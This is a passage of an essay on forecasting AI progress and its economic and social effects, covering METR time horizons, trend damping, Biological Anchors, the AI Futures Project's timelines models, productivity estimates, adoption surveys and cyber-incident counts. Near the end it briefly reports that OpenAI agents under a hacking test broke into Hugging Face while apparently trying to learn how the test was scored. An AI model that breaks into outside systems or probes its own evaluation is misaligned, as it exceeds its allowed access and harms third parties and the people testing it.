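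METR's time-horizon estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. When it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated how long the others would take.

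In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut to the starting value adds a third of a doubling, which delays the dates in the table by one to two months. In May METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the trend continues from Astra's release in September, and a working week is 40 hours, the horizon would reach a working month in about April 2027.

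The update also covered work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A predicted date for a working-month horizon therefore applies to work that a computer can check, and is little help in predicting when AI will choose good research directions.

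### Does an exponential horizon mean exponential ability?

Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by ten may take a larger gain in ability at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

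This could make part of the recent trend an illusion, because AI systems crossed the easy stretch in the period between GPT-4 (under 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes). But Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a doubling every 113 days. All of that growth was beyond the easy stretch, so Fithian's result can't explain most of the fast growth since 2024.

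Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that saying AI ability grows exponentially requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI. He is right about ability in general, but forecasters can still predict the time horizon, since minutes are well-defined units, as long as they don't describe a doubled horizon as doubled intelligence.

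### The Golden Rule and the recent record

J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe (2015) proposed a *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, which is to be conservative by making forecasts that agree with everything known about the past and present. They found 105 papers with experimental comparisons relevant to their guidelines, and 102 of the papers supported the guidelines. On average, ignoring a single guideline raised forecast error by more than 40%.

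For trends, conservatism often means damping, or assuming that growth will slow. Armstrong, Green and Graefe recommend it when a series is unstable, when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data, when short and long trends differ, or when known causes work against the trend. In January 2026, METR's trends since 2019 and since 2024 differed by more than a factor of two, so forecasters following this advice would have been cautious.

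A forecaster can damp a trend by multiplying the growth in each period by a factor φ below 1. After n periods, the number of doublings is:

φ + φ² + … + φⁿ = φ(1 − φⁿ)/(1 − φ)

When the 131-day trend is extended from Opus 4.5, setting φ = 0.9 moves the projected date of a working-month horizon from September 2027 to August 2028. With φ = 0.8, the horizon never reaches a working month, because total growth can't exceed four doublings, which limits the horizon to 85 hours. A forecaster who chooses 0.8 because it looks moderate is therefore making a very strong claim without realizing it.

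The next table tests several rules using what was known in January. Each rule forecasts the longest horizon on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra.

| Rule, starting from 320 minutes in November 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | 14 hours |
| Trend since 2023, damped with φ = 0.9 | 19 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 24 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 49 hours |

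If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the boldest rule gave the closest forecast and every cautious rule's forecast was much too low. This is a single outcome, reported second-hand and measured on a changed set of tasks, so it can't refute a rule supported by 102 papers. But it is consistent with *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in which a METR employee found forecasts from January far too conservative only a month later. The older trend had implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

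Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, estimate that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

Caution also seems more justified when forecasting real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October. These tasks are much shorter than a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that AI's abilities in real work are lower, and growing much more slowly, than METR's trend suggests.

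The evidence for lower ability is strong, but the evidence for slower growth is mixed. Naam compares task lengths at 80% success between June and October. OpenAI's figures show faster growth over a longer period and at lower success rates. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the task length at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, which would weaken both comparisons.

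### What would justify damping now

A forecaster should have a specific reason to expect a slowdown before damping the trend. One possible reason is that companies will run out of room to shift spending towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on this can increase it tenfold by moving money from elsewhere. Once the share reaches 50%, it can only double before the whole budget has to grow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. To use this argument, a forecaster needs to know the current share, which companies rarely publish.

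Slower growth in spending on chips or a deliberate pause by developers would also justify damping the trend. A general feeling that exponential trends can't last is not enough, because it doesn't indicate when growth will slow. METR makes a related point about S-shaped curves, which rise exponentially and then level off. Without data from the levelling-off, tiny changes in the early figures lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

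Some evidence suggests faster growth instead. In November METR published an 11-week investigation of the AI developer Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's main index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months.

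METR was much less sure of all this than the headlines suggested. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and had little confidence in its finding about bottlenecks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

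Given both sets of evidence, a reasonable central forecast for the next year is that the recent trend will continue without slowing down or speeding up. Forecasts beyond a year need wide intervals in both directions.

### Biological Anchors

Extrapolation extends the trend in an output without explaining it, whereas a structural model calculates the output from inputs such as money and chips. For several years, the most influential structural model in AI forecasting was Biological Anchors, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive.

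Cotra first estimated how much computation would be enough to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used estimates from biology as anchors. Her low anchor was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds). Her high anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, was all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. The anchors in between were based on training a neural network roughly as large as a brain. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

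She then projected how much computation a developer could afford, using the price of chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness to spend. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. If computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two years, the affordable amount doubles 1.3 times a year, or grows tenfold every 2.6 years. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement then delays the forecast date by 2.6 years, and the 17 factors of ten between the lowest and highest anchors correspond to 43 years.

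The required computation has the most influence on the result of Cotra's model and the least evidence behind it. Her median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate research would be enough and would need less training. Data on chip prices had little to do with the change. The model's lasting contribution was to separate the assumptions, so that people who disagreed with the date could say which number they would change.

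### The 2025 timelines model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a timelines model with its AI 2027 scenario in 2025. The model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One version estimated how long METR's time horizon would take to reach the length needed for that milestone. It gave substantial probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

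This assumption has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together can't take longer than:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

If D is five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this a central point of a June 2025 critique. Under the superexponential assumption, the data on current AI systems hardly affected the forecast. The table compares two starting points for a forecast of a 167-hour horizon.

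| Starting horizon | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

Making the starting ability 3,600 times lower delays the exponential forecast by almost five years, but the superexponential one by only 16 months. titotal also argued that the model's curves fitted past data poorly when extended backwards, that the authors gave little justification for the 10%, and that people should not base major life decisions on such a model.

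Eli Lifland, replying for the group, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended superexponential growth. He argued that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings of the time horizon may be easier. He also argued that an AI system that could do everything people can do would have no upper limit on its horizon, which exponential growth can't produce in finite time. Lifland added that people have to plan around some view of the future, and that ignoring the model would also mean betting on one.

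Lifland's argument makes it plausible that growth will become superexponential at some point, but it doesn't show that this had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right figure. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like Lifland's, becomes infinite at a finite date. The faster trend since 2024 supports his argument somewhat, but a one-time speed-up would look much the same as the early part of a steady acceleration.

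### The 2026 updates

The group's newer AI Futures Model is more complete. In it, computing power and research labour produce better algorithms. Greater computing power and better algorithms both raise "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for algorithm quality. The model assumes that an Automated Coder arrives at a certain level of effective compute. This is an AI system so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI systems then contribute more of the research labour, which speeds up the rest of the process.

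In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

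Suppose the 80% horizon was one hour at the start of 2026, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Under plain exponential growth, reaching a three-year horizon would take 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Reaching a one-year horizon at the new doubling time would take 44 months, until late 2029. The doubling time therefore matters most. Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier than this calculation gives, so it also depends heavily on the assumption that progress will accelerate.

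By August the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. These weaknesses are close to titotal's objections.

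The group added two measures, developers' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The group extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means AI gives no help. If uplift is 1.5 and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, the excess reaches 4 after 18 months, and engineers then work five times as fast as they would without AI. Adding the two measures moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier.

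METR's report on Anthropic had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (This is consistent with crediting AI with 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The six authors now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with that system would do better with no human researchers than with the world's best researchers and no AI. They used several methods:

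| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them depend on data from Anthropic and would share any errors in it. Self-reports are especially doubtful. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

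The filtered runs need the most caution. Discarding runs that disagree with new evidence is a normal way to update a model, but fewer than 4% of the runs in the most aggressive version remain, so its forecast comes from combinations of assumptions that the group had recently considered very unlikely. The remaining runs may be right, or the model may have the wrong structure, which would make all of its runs unreliable. The group is investigating whether the structure is wrong and has not reached a firm conclusion. When the group also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

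The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small differences in acceleration produce very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for independent groups to challenge the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The simpler version makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

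### When judgement should change a model

Every model in this field contains judgement, from Cotra's weights to Kokotajlo's one-year requirement. Forecasters also have to decide whether to change a model's result when it looks wrong. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts in which company staff could adjust a computer's figure. Large adjustments usually made the forecasts more accurate, probably because staff made them when they had important information that the computer's forecast left out. Small adjustments often made the forecasts less accurate, and upward adjustments were less reliable than downward ones.

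This suggests adjusting a model only for a specific fact that its data don't reflect. Suppose a forecaster's trend predicts that AI will reach a working-month horizon in April 2027, and she then learns that leading developers may halt training for six months from January. Her data don't reflect the halt because it hasn't happened yet. If she thinks the halt is 40% likely and would delay progress by the full six months, she should forecast a 40% chance of a date around October and a 60% chance of one around April. The weighted average of the two dates is late June, which is wrong whether or not the halt happens.

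As with any hybrid method, she should change an input, in this case the months of training, and write down the change before she sees the new date. She should also avoid counting evidence twice. In April the AI Futures Project added Opus 4.6 to its horizon data, which supported a shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because the same model had impressed him. Both changes made the forecast earlier. Making both is legitimate if using the model taught him how much practical work a given horizon allows, which the measurements don't show. If he was mainly impressed that it could handle longer tasks, he counted the same evidence twice.

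Sometimes an expert disagrees with a model but can't name a fact the model leaves out. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) found that a simple average of a model's forecast and a manager's predicted consumer sales better than either one alone. Someone forecasting AI progress could average probabilities in the same way. If the model gives a 70% chance of a working-month horizon by the end of 2027 and an expert who hasn't seen that figure gives 40%, the average is 55%. By publishing all three numbers for many questions, the forecaster can learn whether the expert deserves half the weight.

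## Forecasting the effects of AI on society

Even if a forecaster correctly predicts that AI will complete month-long software projects in 2027, she still won't know how many programmers companies will employ in 2029. That depends on how many companies buy the AI, how they reorganise work around it, and whether cheaper software leads customers to order more.

### From a capability to an effect

The three stages of capability, deployment and societal transformation leave out the changes people have to make in how they work before AI can affect national figures. Adding this step gives four stages: capability, adoption, changed work and aggregate effect.

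Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four links a 50% chance. If the links are independent, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That is probably too low, because the same conditions help several links. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out reliable, making each link 80% likely, or unreliable, making each link 20% likely. Each link still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or about 21%. The forecaster should therefore estimate how likely each link is if the earlier ones have held.

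Dependence between errors also matters when a forecaster estimates the size of an effect. Suppose she multiplies four quantities, such as the share of tasks AI can do and the share of firms that use it, and thinks each could be half or twice her best guess. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product could be off by a factor of 4. If every pair of errors has correlation r on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^√(4 + 12r), which reaches 16 when the errors are perfectly correlated.

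| Correlation between errors | Product could be off by a factor of | Range around a best guess of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1% to 16% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.4% to 36% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25% to 64% |

People's responses can also weaken the link between AI adoption and its effects. Rapid layoffs may lead unions to negotiate limits on AI, so faster adoption could go together with smaller effects. If AI halves the staff time per support call, a company with the same number of calls needs half the staff. But if cheaper service leads it to offer phone support to twice as many customers, it needs as many staff as before.

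AI's effect on an outcome such as employment is the difference between the actual outcome and what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If the share of adults in work falls by three percentage points, but would have fallen by two without AI because of ageing, AI lowered it by one point. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the outcome both with and without AI and, as with conditional forecasts, can check only the first estimate.

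### A forecast built from tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effect. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, forecasts total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

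He needs four inputs, two for each part of the formula.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could help with | 19.9% | Ratings of job tasks |
| Share of that work where using AI would pay within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Experiments with call-centre staff and writers |
| Labour's share of the cost of a task | 57% | Industry data |

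AI therefore affects 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of tasks, and lowers their cost by 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. For comparison, the US Congressional Budget Office expects productivity to grow by about 0.8% a year in the late 2020s.

The calculation is easy to check and change. In the next table, each row except the last changes one input. The new values are invented.

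| Change | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI could help with 40% of work | 1.4% |
| Using AI pays for half of that work | 1.5% |
| Labour costs fall by 50% | 1.3% |
| Labour makes up 75% of costs | 0.9% |
| All four changes | 7.5% |

Each change at most roughly doubles an input, but together they multiply the result by more than ten. Moderate disagreements between an optimist and a pessimist about each input can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about growth.

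The 27% saving is the input most likely to be out of date, because it comes from experiments with early systems. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces it with a projected productivity gain of 175.1%, based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. The paper also drops the 23% factor, which limits Acemoglu's estimate to work where using AI would be profitable. With both changes, the estimated gain over ten years is 20%, 28 times Acemoglu's.

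Much of that difference comes from treating a 175.1% rise in productivity as a 175.1% saving, though nobody can save more than the whole cost. Someone who does 2.75 times as much work per hour needs 36% of the original time, and so saves 64%. Using 64% lowers the gain from 20% to about 7%, and also restoring Acemoglu's 23% lowers it to 1.7%. The better experiments therefore support more than double his forecast, but most of the remaining difference comes from assuming that firms will find AI worth using wherever it can help.

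Acemoglu thinks his figure may be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the measured savings come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, and that he expects smaller savings from complex tasks that depend on context. His critics can answer that the formula covers only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, either of which could matter more than those savings.

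Other economists have used similar methods and got larger numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. Their range depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate.

### A model of rapid growth

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists published estimates of AI's effect on yearly economic growth. AI adds 0.29 percentage points in an estimate from the European Central Bank and 30 in one from Epoch AI.

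The larger estimate comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model in which investors buy chips and fund research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Developers use some of the resulting computing power to train models that can do a larger share of human tasks, and the rest to run "digital workers". These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which raise output further. The number of digital workers can grow as fast as factories make chips, while raising more human workers takes decades.

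Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, compared with about 3% today. The same settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped to build the model, call extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In the model, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investors behave so differently.

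A common objection to such forecasts is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back growth. A restaurant with free accounting still needs cooks. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and GATE includes it through a number ρ, which is more negative when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If AI makes a share s of all tasks practically free, and people stay in the remaining tasks, output from labour is multiplied by:

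(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

With s at 30% and GATE's default ρ of −0.65, output rises by 73%. If ρ is −3, it rises by only 13%. The time this takes matters as much as the size. A 73% rise over three years is growth of 20% a year, but over ten years it is 5.6% a year. (GATE itself also includes capital and lets people move to other tasks by default.)

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the GATE model's predictions less extreme by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that displaced workers never move to other tasks. The model still predicted 12% growth when AI could do 40% of tasks.

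Dietrich Vollrath, an economist quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, doubts that any model of this kind can avoid the bottleneck. People want both shoes and live concerts. If shoes become very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further progress in shoemaking adds less and less to the economy. Farming similarly became vastly more productive and shrank to a small share of rich economies.

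A more serious weakness for forecasting is that GATE hardly separates capability from adoption. Its growth figures depend on what AI can do, with no delay while firms learn to use it. It also assumes that digital workers can replace people in physical tasks without robots. These simplifications raise its growth estimates, while leaving out progress in technologies other than AI lowers them. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The economist Ben Golub, reviewing the model, calls some of its assumptions controversial but values it as a starting point for argument. GATE is useful for finding which assumptions lead to rapid growth, but its 23% figure should not be treated as a forecast.

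### Economists' forecasts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts from industry and policy organisations, superforecasters and members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Each person forecast the US economy without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and again assuming that progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP).

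| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even if it happens, the median economist gave only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7%, a rate well below GATE's 12%. The economists explained their low growth forecasts mostly by slow adoption, but also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

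The survey also provides a rough estimate of AI's effect on work. Economists expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and to 59.2% in the slow scenario. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly that many lost jobs to AI. But AI systems in the slow scenario can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so the comparison is not with a world without AI. The researchers also acknowledge that a world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways.

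Government policy could change participation by about as much as the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios, which is about two percentage points in 2030. The economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation by one or two points, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by two. Forecasting employment in 2030 therefore partly depends on predicting what Congress will do.

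The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2029 into its sources. About 84% came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario contributed 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen contributed only 0.3%.

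The method slightly exaggerates this result because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who disagree about which of those is more likely appear to disagree about economics. Expected growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation, correcting for this would move about two of the 16.1 percentage points. The result is less convincing for 2050 because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Economists who imagine very different AI systems in the 2040s would also appear to disagree about economics.

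The sample may also be unrepresentative. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct them if the respondents had unusual opinions about AI.

### How fast will AI spread?

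The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to unfold. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products built on it, the spread of those products, and the necessary changes to organisations and laws. In O'Reilly's account, the organisational and legal changes take longest.

Their main example is electricity, which took decades to make factories more productive. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. By analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot may gain little until it reorganises their jobs.

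Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. Narayanan cites an early estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of those hours. He adds that slow adoption slows invention, because AI now has to learn by doing real work, which is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

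Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the reorganisation that follows the spread of a technology, so the speed at which software spreads doesn't refute it. A better reply is that capable AI could do much of the reorganising. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redraw the factory's floor plan, an AI system might study how a company works, write the software to connect its databases and train the staff. If it could also take over a remote worker's job using the same instructions and tools as the worker, the company would have little to rearrange.

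Critics also question what early evidence shows. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is sound because slow adoption of systems that often make mistakes is weak evidence about how quickly systems that rarely do will be adopted. Later adoption could still be slow, though, because hospitals and banks also have to deal with regulators and liability, and a more capable AI system can't settle those matters for them.

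Growth forecasts depend heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI. Suppose AI eventually raises productivity by 20%. If firms take ten years to adopt it, productivity grows by an extra 1.8% a year. If they take forty, the extra growth is less than 0.5% a year, which would be hard to detect.

Forecasters could test the two views by predicting when AI will be used in 10% of working hours. Hours of use would have to double between 1.5 and 4.3 times from Narayanan's range to reach that level. This would take less than five years if they double every year, and between 4.5 and 13 years if they double every three years. Adoption will probably be faster in programming and other work that people do entirely on computers than in nursing or construction, so forecasters could make separate predictions for these kinds of work.

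### Counting the firms that use AI

Data on AI adoption are less reliable than they appear because they depend on the wording of survey questions. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about their use of AI. Until late 2025, it asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

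The reported share of firms using AI jumped from roughly 10% to 18% with a new survey question, although firms' behavior had hardly changed. On the new question, the share then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about half a percentage point a month, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A trend line through both sets of figures would have shown much faster growth.

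A forecaster who in mid-2025 gave a 5% chance that the bureau would report at least 15% by early 2026 would have been wrong because of an edit to the questionnaire. Resolution criteria for such a forecast should therefore quote the survey question. Ideally, statisticians would ask both versions for a few months so that forecasters could convert one series into the other. Without that overlap, forecasters have to assume that the wording caused the entire jump.

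Even if a survey always asks firms the same question about whether they use AI, the share that say yes measures only part of adoption. A shop with five employees counts as much as a company with 50,000, and a firm that used AI once counts as much as one that depends on it. Suppose all firms are about the same size, 22% of them use AI, and AI is involved in 5% of the hours worked at the firms that use it. AI is then involved in only about 1% of all hours worked.

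### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI may already be affecting employment is among workers at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could help with many of its tasks. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19%, though they found no widespread displacement.

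Such a gap doesn't measure how many jobs AI has eliminated. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads seven of those in exposed jobs to take unexposed ones instead. Exposed occupations then employ 93 and unexposed ones 107, a gap of 13%, but all 200 people still have work. AI has also changed the comparison group, so it no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

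The gap may also have a cause other than AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. This suggests that something else, such as weaker demand in the same industries, hurt young workers. However, surveys measure adoption poorly, and the errors would make a real link look weaker. Firms that have not adopted AI might also hire fewer beginners because they expect to use it later.

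Pay in exposed jobs rose while employment fell. Karger and colleagues consider this consistent with firms keeping fewer, more experienced people, but average pay would also rise if junior staff left and only better-paid staff remained, so wages don't settle the matter. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable, so there is little to explain in overall employment so far.

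On balance, the gap is real and AI is a plausible cause, but the data don't yet show how much of it is due to AI. A forecaster can still predict the size of the gap in 2028, and should ask separately whether it will be larger at firms that use AI heavily. She should be careful about using exposure scores to predict which occupations will shrink, because Karger and colleagues found no relationship between an occupation's score and whether economists expected its employment to grow.

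### Serious cyber incidents

Forecasters also try to predict harms that economic statistics don't capture. Cyberattacks are a useful case because governments count them, although most victims of smaller attacks never report them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which classifies the incidents it handles by how much damage they do, counted 4 "highly significant" incidents in the year to August 2023, 12 the next year and 18 the year after.

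If such incidents occur independently at a constant rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 18 a year, there is about a 97% chance of between 10 and 27 next year, and only a 0.6% chance of 30 or more. But the rate does not appear to be constant. If it had stayed at 4 a year, the chance of 12 or more incidents the following year would have been about 0.1%. Either attacks became more common or the centre learned of more of them.

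AI could change the rate again. It may help criminals find weaknesses in software and attack many targets at once, but it may also help defenders repair those weaknesses first. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate doubles to 36, her probability of 30 or more incidents rises from 0.6% to about 18%. Nearly all of that 18% comes from her judgement about whether the rate will change, so more years of past data would barely improve the forecast.

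The constant-rate calculation also assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely. If criminals use the same AI tool to exploit a flaw in software that thousands of companies run, serious incidents will cluster. Years with very few incidents and years with very many will then both be more common than a Poisson distribution implies.

Attacks caused by AI are even harder to forecast, because the official count doesn't record AI's role. Almost every attack may soon involve some AI, if only to write a convincing email. A useful question might count only attacks in which an AI system carried out most of the steps without a person directing it. It should also specify whether accidents count. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that the agents were mainly trying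 to understand how the test was scored. That incident might count in a question about damage caused by AI systems, but not in one about criminal attacks.

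## What makes a forecast good

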